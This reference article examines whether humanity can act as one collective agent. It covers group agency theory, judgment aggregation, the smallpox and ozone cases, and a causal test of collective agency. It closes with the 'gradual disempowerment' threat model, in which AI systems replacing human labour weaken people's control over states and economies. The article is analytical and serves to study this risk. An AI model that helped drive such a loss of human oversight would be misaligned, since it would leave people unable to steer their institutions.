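# Whether humanity can act as one collective agent when AI systems take part in its institutions

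## What makes a group an agent

Collective agency is the ability of a group of people to form judgments, adopt aims and act on them as a single body. Some writers argue that humanity will lose whatever collective agency it has as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over work inside states, companies and international organisations. The question is whether humanity can act as one agent once AI systems take part in the institutions through which it makes decisions.

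People often say that a government fears a recession, a church holds to its doctrine or a company wants a larger share of the market. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, especially in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, take some of these statements literally rather than as shorthand for the fears and wishes of ministers, clergy and managers. On their view, certain organised groups are group agents because they have something like beliefs and aims of their own and act on them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), which classifies the senses in which something can count as an agent, describes List's version of this view as the most systematic recent account of collective agency.

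### The conditions for agency

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which draws a parallel between corporations and AI systems, List sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs about the world, and motivational states, such as desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings in the light of the two. His example is a man who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. List offers the three conditions as a minimum, while *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), which discusses the 2011 book, presents them as necessary and jointly sufficient.

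The conception is functional, in that it defines the states by what they do, whatever they are made of, so neurons, circuits and committee minutes can all qualify. In a company, the accounts and sales forecasts represent the world, the charter and annual targets supply the motivation, and the staff and contracts provide the means of acting.

An agent must not only pursue a goal but also adapt how it does so to different circumstances. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates this by contrasting a sunflower with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table. The sunflower turns reliably towards the sun but lacks this flexibility, and nobody would call it an agent. The robot has to detect whether an object lies on its side, then adjust its approach and grip to the object's size, shape and position.

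The same test applies to groups. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are a mere collection, and ascribing beliefs and aims to them as a body would explain nothing. Workers on strike, or villagers who together provide a public good, coordinate and may share intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives more everyday examples, such as several people painting a house. List still attributes the agency in these cases to the individuals, because he holds that people can act jointly without forming a further agent.

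Pettit gives the example of strangers on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain into the water. They share a goal and carry out a plan that none of them could carry out alone. But there is no fact about what the group would have done if a life raft had been available, or if they had been on a hike and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess what plan the individuals would have come up with. A corporation, church or club, by contrast, has procedures for making plans. For a fair range of situations, there is therefore a fact, though a somewhat indeterminate one, about what it would come to believe and do. This remains true when its personnel change.

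List argues from two premises that certain organised groups really are agents, and are not just conveniently described that way. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of these groups' behaviour without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational maximisers, for example, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. The second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The conclusion is only as firm as the social science behind it, which List acknowledges by calling the justification provisional.

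List allows that a group agent may contain deep conflicts over its direction, so disagreement does not by itself prevent a group of any size, including humanity, from being an agent. Size and interdependence do not make a group an agent either. Eight billion people could constantly affect one another and still be a mere collection of individuals, like pedestrians on a street.

The account is somewhat imprecise about which groups count as agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that philosophical frameworks generally lack the formal machinery to identify collective agents or predict when they will emerge. List and Pettit have, however, been precise about one part of the problem. A group that is to act on its beliefs needs those beliefs to be coherent, and it usually has to form them from its members' votes.

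### The discursive dilemma

Judgment aggregation combines members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of group judgments. Suppose a company's three-member board must decide whether to pause work on a new AI system. Before voting, the members agree that the company should pause if and only if the system is dangerous and a pause would reduce the danger.

| | Is the system dangerous? | Would a pause reduce the danger? | Should we pause? |
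|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has reasoned correctly. B thinks the system is dangerous but a pause would be useless, and C thinks a pause would reduce any danger but sees none, so both vote against pausing. If the board decides every question by majority, it holds that the system is dangerous, that a pause would reduce the danger, and that it should not pause, which contradicts the rule that all three members accept. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another although every voter is consistent. It arises because A and B form the majority that thinks the system is dangerous, while A and C form the majority that thinks a pause would reduce the danger, and only A belongs to both.

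Legal scholars were the first to find this pattern, in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take a case from that literature in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and hence whether the defendant is liable. The votes split as they did on the board. If the court counts votes on liability, the defendant is not liable, but if it counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant is liable.

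In their second case, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one. If the company follows the votes on the premises, it is committed to a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

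A group can also become inconsistent by voting on one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that resolves by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its two earlier resolutions bear on the answer. If different majorities prevail on the three dates, the party can end up with an inconsistent programme even though no member has ever held one.

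### The impossibility theorem

A board might hope that the fault lies with simple majority voting and that some cleverer rule would avoid it. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. It assumes that each member's own judgments are in perfect logical order. Three conditions then concern the way in which the rule treats members and propositions:

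- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member is individually rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views. If two members swapped all their judgments, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how members judge that proposition, and it depends on their judgments in the same way for every proposition. Formally, a single function *f* turns the list of members' answers (1 for acceptance, 0 otherwise) into the group's answer, whatever the proposition.

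The other three conditions concern the group judgments that come out:

- Completeness: for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- Consistency: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: if the propositions that the group accepts logically entail another on the agenda, the group accepts that one too.

No rule satisfies all six. The board's votes are enough to prove this for three members. Let P be "the system is dangerous" and Q be "a pause would reduce the danger", so that the board should pause if and only if "P and Q" is true. A and B support P, A and C support Q, and B and C support the negation of "P and Q". Anonymity makes it irrelevant who the supporters are, and systematicity requires the same number of supporters to have the same effect for every proposition, so the board has to accept all three propositions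 or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts the negation it has accepted. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q" entails P, which the board has not accepted.

The general proof extends this case to groups of any size. For larger odd numbers, List adds members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair raises the support for each of the three propositions by one, which keeps their counts equal. The argument for even numbers is simpler. If half of the group accepts "P and Q" and half accepts its negation, the rule must accept both or neither.

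The proof does not depend on majority voting, so the theorem also applies to rules that require two-thirds or unanimity. It resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings of alternatives, but it concerns judgments about what is true rather than preferences. Majority voting still produces coherent results for many combinations of views, but the theorem shows that it cannot guarantee them.

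Systematicity is the easiest of the conditions to doubt. List and Pettit call it more controversial than the other two on their first list, and concede in a note that it is demanding. It would require a board to treat "the system is dangerous" and "we should pause" in the same way, even though the second rests on the first. Many groups treat such propositions differently, which is one way to avoid the impossibility result.

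### Why a coherent group must sometimes overrule its majority

List and Pettit consider six solutions, each of which has the group give up one condition. They immediately dismiss two of them, which are to tolerate contradictions and to refuse to draw the consequences of what the group accepts. Either would leave the group with judgments that can hardly guide action. Groups use the other four in practice.

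A group can give up universal domain and hope that its members' views converge. Discussion might bring members to the point where they can be lined up from left to right with the supporters of each proposition all on one side of its opponents. Majority voting then gives consistent results for any odd number of voters, because the majority agrees with the middle member on every question. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way as they voted. If C had rejected both premises, the order A, B, C would have worked, and the board would have adopted B's views. But discussion may not produce convergence, and a group cannot decree it.

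A second way is to accept only propositions that have a supermajority and leave the rest undecided. With *k* questions on the agenda, the accepted propositions are consistent if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. For the board's three questions, this means more than two-thirds, so all three members must agree. No answer has three votes, so the board reaches no view on any of the questions. List and Pettit expect that most groups working this way would get nothing done.

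A group gives up anonymity when it makes one person's judgments decisive. They observe that many corporate bodies work roughly this way, with directors who keep the whole in order, subject to appeal or a shareholder revolt. A group gives up systematicity when it gives some questions priority, voting on the premises and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Under this procedure, the board decides to pause.

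Under the agreed rule, the board has only four complete and coherent sets of answers to choose from (yes, yes, yes; yes, no, no; no, yes, no; and no, no, no), and the majority's set of yes, yes, no is not among them. If the members do not change their minds and the board must answer every question coherently, it has to contradict the majority on at least one. If it reasons from the premises, it overrules B and C on the pause. If it treats B's judgments as decisive, it overrules A and C on whether a pause would help. If it starts from the refusal to pause and reasons backwards, it has to deny a premise that most of its members accept. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent must give up some responsiveness to its members in order to be coherent.

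They take this as support for their larger thesis. An observer who knew only how the members voted on pausing could not work out the board's decision, because the decision depends on their votes on other questions and on the procedure. In that sense the group has a view of its own. It has no separate mind, however, and List describes the foundations of group agency as individualistic in *Group agency and social ontology*. Critics reject the inference. One of them, Flanagan (2017), denies that such results make group agency irreducible to the agency of individuals in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*

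However that dispute is resolved, whoever sets the agenda and the procedure has a good deal of power over the outcome, without changing anyone's mind. The same three people with the same opinions will pause or carry on depending on which questions the board treats as premises, and List and Pettit find no independent way to tell premises from conclusions.

### Outcomes that no group decided on

The dilemma presupposes a body that is trying to reach a common view. Much of what happens among people comes about without such a body, and the standard tool for describing it is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In symbols, if party *i* chooses *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and the others choose *s*<sub>−*i*</sub>, the situation is an equilibrium when, for every party *i* and every alternative *t* open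 to it, *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>−*i*</sub>) ≥ *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*, *s*<sub>−*i*</sub>), where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how good the result is for that party.

Suppose the board's company has one rival, which faces the same choice. Each gets a result worth 3 if both pause and 2 if both carry on. If only one carries on, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The company does better by carrying on whether the rival pauses (4 against 3) or carries on (2 against 1). The same is true for the rival, so both carry on. This is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer that both pause.

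An equilibrium can be good for everyone, as when all drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road. But stability and order are not evidence of an agent. Each of the two companies may be a clear example of a group agent, with consistent judgments and the means to act on them, while the pair has no judgment about pausing. Neither company decided that both should carry on, and the pair had no procedure for making a joint decision.

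### Coherence, capacity to act and human control of aims

Arguments about AI and institutions often fail to distinguish three properties. Coherence is how consistent a group's judgments and choices are with one another and over time. Capacity to act is the group's ability to carry out its decisions. Human control of aims is people's ability, through institutions, to set, contest and revise what those institutions pursue.

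A group can have coherence, capacity or control by its members without having the others. A commission of inquiry may produce a well-reasoned report but have no power to carry out any of its recommendations. A government that pays farmers to grow tobacco and pays clinics to help smokers quit has ample capacity but little coherence. A club that gives every member a veto keeps its aims under its members' control but may never act. Coherence can also come at the expense of control. The simplest solution to the discursive dilemma is to appoint one person whose judgments count as the group's, but this leaves everyone else without a say.

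According to the theory of group agency, a group agent must be fairly coherent and capable, but its members need not have much control over it. Pettit holds that human beings form group agents only by knowingly going along with what the group requires of them, whereas ants and bees contribute more or less automatically. People need not go along freely or even willingly, however. In his example, workers who sign up with a corporation because the alternative is starvation still sustain a group agent. A collective subject is a group agent whose members also take part in setting its aims and can regard its decisions as theirs.

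A group can comfortably meet List's conditions for agency even if all its members are human and none of them can change its aim. A hypothetical copper company illustrates this. Its founder left a deed that makes the largest possible output its only aim, and neither shareholders nor courts can amend the deed. The directors vote on premises and accept the conclusions that follow, which keeps the company's judgments consistent from year to year. The company owns the mines, the railway and the port, and it carries out its decisions. A director who questions the aim loses the seat, and the miners, like Pettit's workers, have nowhere else to earn a living.

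## How far humanity already acts as one agent

Although humanity has no charter or governing board, writers on the long-term future describe it as prudent, reckless or impatient, as if it had a character of its own. The philosopher Toby Ord defends a version of this view in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*. He asks readers to take the perspective of humanity itself, by which he means the hundred billion people who have lived, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote in 2020, and everyone still to come.

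### Ord's proposal and his concession

In his 2020 book, quoted in Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), Ord looks at humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time". He calls the dispositions that help its chances of flourishing civilizational virtues, such as patience, and those that harm its chances civilizational vices. He leaves open whether these traits have moral significance in themselves or are only a convenient way to diagnose weaknesses.

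Ord's main diagnosis is that humanity is immature. A typical species survives for about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which is like being sixteen in an eighty-year life. He writes that, like an adolescent, humanity is quickly gaining strength and is careless about risk.

He also concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He answers that the same is true of every collective agent, and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

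List likewise allows a group agent to have deep conflicts. But humanity, unlike a divided company, has no general procedure for reaching decisions. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. Most of the people Ord counts as members of humanity are also dead or unborn, so they can neither set aims nor contest them. The living can act for their sake, but humanity "over all time" could not be a collective subject.

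Ord, however, does not need humanity to be a collective agent already. He asks what people could accomplish if they acted together and what responsibilities they bear jointly. One can ask the same about Pettit's strangers on the beach before they have joined hands. Some social theorists reject even the idea of a single human subject, but a reader can accept Ord's question without believing that such a subject already exists.

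Sandberg goes further, arguing that humanity has a character, shows collective agency and has something akin to free will. One objection, from some theories of history, is that large patterns follow fixed laws whatever individuals intend, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. Sandberg replies that in human affairs the effects of small events can grow until they change the larger pattern. He cites the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where the ideas of particular people, and a fair amount of chance, produced the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

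That is a good reply to determinism, but it does less to establish agency, because a small group can change the world without humanity as a whole deciding anything, as happened with the rise of agriculture. Sandberg himself calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy questionable. He argues that institutions let people reflect on where they are going, but that a system of states with no authority above them gives those institutions too little control over what people jointly do. He adds that coordination does sometimes achieve worldwide change, citing as one example the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Ord's example is the eradication of smallpox. These are among the best cases available, so they give a fair idea of how much joint agency there has been.

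### Smallpox eradication

In 1958 the Soviet delegation to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from neighbouring countries. Its delegates therefore argued that governments could stop paying for protection only if smallpox disappeared everywhere, and they offered 25 million doses of vaccine. The Assembly, which had the authority to decide, adopted the proposal. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) reconstruct the negotiations from the archives in *Re-assessing the Foundations*.

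The WHO's Director-General, Marcolino Candau, then sent all member states a questionnaire about their smallpox cases, their vaccination plans and the money they could commit. Fifty replied, and some of those had no smallpox. In List's terms, the organisation had acquired an aim and was trying to form a picture of the world, but it had poor information.

Money was a harder problem. In 1961 Peru's delegate suggested paying for the smallpox campaign from the WHO's regular budget, but withdrew the motion when others worried about higher national contributions. In 1963 a United States proposal for $10 million failed to win a majority. In 1966 the British delegate wanted to cap spending at $1 million and otherwise postpone the programme. In an interview, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), the American doctor who directed the campaign says the Assembly debated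 for three days. It then approved $2.4 million a year for ten years with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had already failed, and many delegates doubted that this one would do better.

So the Assembly held its aim for eight years but declined to spend much on it. Even Candau, the WHO's director-general, may not have believed in it. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* repeats D. A. Henderson's account that Candau expected failure and wanted an American director so that the Americans would take the blame. But Isao Arita, who later led the smallpox unit, remembered Candau defending the programme in 1966, and Bhattacharya and Campani treat the conflict between the two memoirs as unresolved.

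States kept most of the capacity to act. Each government ran its own campaign under its own laws, while WHO staff advised on request and helped coordinate work across borders. The 1966 plan estimated the total cost at $180 million, with 30% expected to come from international funds. Candau proposed that the WHO's regular budget supply at least 40% of that international share, or about $22 million, which was 12% of the total cost.

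The WHO could not order a government to comply. It relied on reporting, checking and practical help, and Henderson and Klepac describe how this worked:

- Laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada tested the vaccines. They found that perhaps 80% or more of those intended for use in 1967 were seriously substandard. Consultants wrote a production manual, the United Nations children's fund supplied freeze-drying machines, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the standard.
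- Health centres had to report every week, even if they had seen no cases, and a team then went to each outbreak to vaccinate the people around it. In India the reports passed through a hierarchy of offices that delayed and sometimes altered them. The programme responded by sending 130,000 health workers to search villages, and eventually every house, within ten days at a time.
- In Somalia, officials refused to report cases until these had become epidemics.

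Diplomacy also made some WHO reports less accurate. Assessors who visited Afghanistan in the mid-1960s found little political support for eradication, but headquarters cut this criticism from draft reports to protect future cooperation. Bhattacharya and Campani also point to the historian Paul Greenough's work on the use of force in South Asia and the widespread resistance to it. People whom officials vaccinated by force had little reason to regard the campaign as their own decision.

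The campaign to eradicate smallpox still succeeded. The disease was endemic in 31 countries in 1967 and in five by 1973, and the last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977.

Smallpox eradication was unusually well suited to joint action. The vaccine could survive tropical heat for more than a month. A new two-pronged needle needed only a quarter of the usual dose, and a vaccinator could learn to use it in fifteen minutes. The rash was so distinctive that schoolchildren in Indonesia who were shown a picture of it could name the houses where people had it.

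The incentives were unusual too. The vaccine was costly and sometimes dangerous, as Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* explains, so rich countries without smallpox also gained when they could stop vaccinating. But they could stop only if every country eliminated the disease. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes eradication under some conditions as a coordination game in which either every country eliminates the disease or none does. Unlike the two AI companies, a country in such a game has reason to do its part once it is confident the others will do theirs.

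Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the ratio of global benefits to costs for smallpox eradication at more than 400 to 1. He argues that, in theory, countries should not have been tempted to leave the financing to others, yet raising the money proved difficult and success was not inevitable. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to generalise from smallpox, because states nearly failed to fund a project that would benefit practically everyone and that no powerful industry had reason to oppose. Smallpox was still the only human disease to have been eradicated when *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* appeared in 2017.

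### The Montreal Protocol

Protecting the ozone layer looked much more like the dilemma of the two AI companies. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Any country that gave them up would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone else, so each had a reason to let others go first.

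Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, and each state then decided for itself whether to join. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. At later meetings, the member countries agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Every UN member state has since ratified the treaty.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol got countries to join largely by changing their incentives. The Protocol forbids its parties to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. This ban has little effect on an outsider when few countries belong, but once most large economies have joined, an outsider loses most of its market and suppliers, and joining becomes the better choice. The treaty also came into force only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption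 of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no early member risked acting almost alone. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs.

Parties report their production and trade every year, and a committee examines cases of countries missing their targets. The usual response is a plan and some assistance, though a country can also lose treaty privileges. As with smallpox, the people who ran the system achieved more through help than through punishment, though they could also use the trade rules as a threat, which the WHO could not.

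The industry was also unusual, because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes to sell instead. A treaty that required millions of firms and households to give up something that has no replacement would be a harder test.

The treaty's provision for later decisions is the most interesting one for the theory of group agency. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits also bind the states that voted against them. Within this narrow field, the parties therefore have a procedure for forming a common judgment from new evidence, which the human chain on the beach lacked. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

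Both cases meet List's conditions reasonably well, each for one subject. However, the members were states, and most people took part only through governments that many of them had never elected. The two bodies also did not together form a larger one. The World Health Assembly had no authority over refrigerators, and no higher body weighed the cost of protecting the ozone layer against the cost of vaccinating children. To the extent that humanity's joint agency exists, it is divided among separate bodies that share many members.

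### Agency as predictability

Both assessments looked for procedures inside an organisation. Another approach is to ignore a group's internal workings and test whether treating it as one agent helps an observer predict what it will do. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond formalise this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

One way to test whether a group is a collective agent is to compare a detailed model, in which every individual makes choices, with a simpler one, in which a single agent replaces the group. The simpler model is a valid summary if it gives the same results as the detailed one after every intervention under consideration. An intervention is a deliberate change to the situation, such as a tax that makes pollution less attractive. If the single agent also responds rationally to some goal, the group counts as a collective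 agent. In practice the match can be approximate, which makes agency a matter of degree.

Anything passes the test for some goal. A stone, for example, counts as an agent with respect to a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, because no other behaviour would achieve that goal better. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when its circumstances do. They also prove that, under certain technical assumptions, a group whose members never adjust to their circumstances cannot be a non-trivial agent.

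Two of their examples bear on humanity. The first, an actor-critic system, shows that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. This common machine learning design has two components. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic scores highest. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave exactly like a single agent that does.

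In the second example, two agents want the same thing. Each chooses 0 or 1. If both choose 0 they each get 1, if both choose 1 they each get 2, and otherwise they get nothing. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents may settle on 0 and 0, which is also a Nash equilibrium. They count as a collective agent if each chooses expecting the other to adapt, but not if each merely responds as well as it can to what the other is doing. So even complete agreement about aims would not be enough to make humanity an agent.

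### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond try out the approach on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* of country *c* gets the utility

*U*<sub>*ci*</sub> = *a*<sub>*ci*</sub>*q*<sub>*c*</sub> − *b*<sub>*ci*</sub>*q*<sub>*c*</sub>² − *d*<sub>*ci*</sub>*Q*²

where *q*<sub>*c*</sub> is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the total for the world. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes each further unit less beneficial, and the third is the damage from everyone's pollution. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers some citizens' *a*, as a tax or a persuasive campaign might.

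In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens take part in a Nash equilibrium. The simpler model has only five players, the countries, each with a utility of the same form. A neural network learns from 1,000 sample interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries'. The researchers then compare the simpler model's predictions with the true outcomes for 500 new interventions. Their baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would have occurred without the intervention.

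They compare three voting rules:

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their *a*, *b* and *d*, and a system of payments makes honesty each citizen's best policy. The country then chooses the pollution level that gives its citizens the highest total utility.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of the levels that its citizens favour.
- Under random dictator, the country picks one citizen by lot and does what is best for that citizen.

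| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result follows partly from the setup. When a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, that sum has the same mathematical form as the utility in the simpler model, so the country is the kind of agent that model describes. The remaining error comes from the fitting. Jørgensen and colleagues call maximising the sum an unrealistic rule and include it as a simple reference case.

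Median voting is more informative, because it wasn't guaranteed to fit. It probably fits so well because each citizen has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. A country of such voters behaves much as its middle citizen would. A different citizen may become the middle one when preferences change, but in a large population the new one will usually want something similar.

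Random dictator fails for the opposite reason. Each decision is coherent because one person makes it, but the next draw may pick someone with quite different wishes, so the country has no settled aims for an observer to discover. Treating the country as one steady agent predicts its behaviour worse than ignoring the intervention does, even though the researchers supplied an estimate of how much the citizens mind the damage instead of having the model infer it.

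The simulation is a stylised proof of concept, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond say they preferred simplicity to realistic assumptions. The citizens' preferences are random numbers, there are no parties, newspapers or lobbyists, and the fitting assumes that interventions change a country's taste for pollution but not its sensitivity to damage. The percentages therefore do not measure how far any real country is an agent. The simulation also tests only whether each country behaves as an agent, not whether the five together do, which is the question that matters for humanity.

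### An apparent agent that nobody chose

A smaller world is enough to find out what such a test could say about several countries at once. The following example is this reference's own arithmetic and not a result from the paper. It uses the same form of utility for two identical countries,

*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², with *A* = 12, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1,

where *q* is a country's own emissions and *Q* is the total for both.

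Each country raises its emissions until a little more would no longer benefit it, which happens when 12 − 2*q* − 2*Q* = 0. Since the countries are alike, *Q* = 2*q*, so 12 = 6*q* and each country emits 2. Total emissions are 4, and each country gets 24 − 4 − 16 = 4.

If the two countries maximised their combined utility, each would also count the damage its emissions do to the other. The condition would then be 12 − 2*q* − 4*Q* = 0, which gives 12 = 10*q*. Each would emit 1.2, for a total of 2.4, and each would get 14.4 − 1.44 − 5.76 = 7.2, which would leave both much better off.

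So far this is the same dilemma that the two AI companies faced. But now consider the quantity

*P* = Σ(*Aq* − *Bq*²) − *DQ*²,

in which the sum runs over both countries. *P* adds up the benefits that the two countries get from their own emissions and subtracts the damage once, although the damage in fact falls on both of them. If one country changes its emissions slightly, *P* changes by exactly as much as that country's own utility does. The equilibrium is therefore also the point at which *P* is highest.

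| | Equilibrium | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions of each country | 2 | 1.2 |
| Total emissions | 4 | 2.4 |
| Utility of each country | 4 | 7.2 |
| *P* | 24 | 20.16 |

An observer who saw only the emissions could thus describe the pair as one agent maximising *P*. The description would also hold after interventions. Suppose a tax lowers the first country's *A* from 12 to 9. In the new equilibrium, the first country emits 1 and the second emits 2.5, because the second takes advantage of the cleaner air. An agent maximising *P* would choose the same emissions, both here and after any other change in either country's *A*, so the pair fully meets the standard of prediction.

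Yet neither country wants *P* to be high. Each cares about its own benefits and its own damage, and an authority acting for both would count the damage twice, once for each country. No one has proposed *P* as an aim or could vote it down. Sandberg makes a related point that markets may bring about general prosperity without anyone aiming at it, because the result is an equilibrium and not a collective desire. An engineer combined the two components of the actor-critic system to obtain the reward, but nobody designed the interaction between the two countries.

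Suppose instead that someone offers the two governments an enforceable treaty that limits each to 1.2. Both would sign, since each would gain 3.2. An agent that really wanted to maximise *P* would refuse, because *P* would fall from 24 to 20.16. The description of the pair as an agent is therefore accurate only as long as the two governments have no means of deciding together.

The result of a behavioural test thus depends on which interventions the observer tries. If the observer tried only taxes, the test would attribute to the two countries an aim that neither holds. A claim that humanity is acting as one agent therefore also needs evidence of a procedure by which the parties could have chosen something else. The delegates who voted on smallpox in 1966 had such a procedure, and three fewer votes would have changed the decision.

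## How institutions could stop depending on people

The governments whose delegates voted on smallpox in 1966 needed people for nearly everything they did. Taxpayers paid for the vaccine, clerks counted the cases, and vaccinators walked from house to house. An institution that needs people has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative, whether or not its leaders care about them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over institutions because AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover.

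### The six claims

AI researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues what people want it to pursue. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to economies, cultures and states, which are aligned to the extent that they produce outcomes people want. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Today's economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
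2. Two things keep them aligned. People control them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these influences weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
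5. Economy, culture and state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others worse.
6. If the losses accumulate, people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they live in, which would be an existential catastrophe even if they survived for a time.

Kulveit and colleagues' first claim is only that present institutions serve people well enough that people have something to lose. They do not claim that these institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

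Most of the argument rests on the second claim, particularly the idea that dependence protects people even when nobody is exercising control. A finance minister who cares only about revenue still has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, even if no voter demands it, because educated and healthy workers earn more and pay more tax. The idea is hard to test because no large state has ever managed without its people's work.

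The fourth claim is that AI systems can remove limits on faults that institutions already have. A news site that earns money from attention has a reason to publish alarming stories. Its editors limit how far it goes, since some of them would be ashamed of the worst stories and none can write a thousand headlines a night. An AI system that tests headlines and keeps whichever draws the most readers has neither limit unless someone builds them in.

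The fifth claim links the separate problems. Owners of a concentrated economy can pay for media and lobbying, media shape what voters ask for, and governments write the rules for the economy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) had already connected the economy to government, warning that mass job losses and concentrated economic power could undermine democratic institutions.

All of this could happen even if no AI system deceives anyone or disobeys. Each system may do what its employer asks, and each employer may prefer AI to human workers because it is cheaper or better, especially when rival companies and states are doing the same.

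### One state, from taxes to elections

The figures below are invented. They compare a hypothetical democracy, which taxes all income at 30%, before and after AI takes over most of its work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

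The government now has three times as much money and could double every pension. But people can put less pressure on it by refusing to work. A general strike would once have cost it at least 18 of its 30 units of revenue, and probably more, since machines stood idle without workers. Now a strike would cost it 9 of 90. The government also loses much of its financial reason to educate people and keep them healthy.

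This leverage has mattered in the past. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites van Noort's argument that manufacturing employment favours democracy because it makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. The paper adds that democratic states in the early twentieth century responded to industrial workers with social security and formal collective bargaining.

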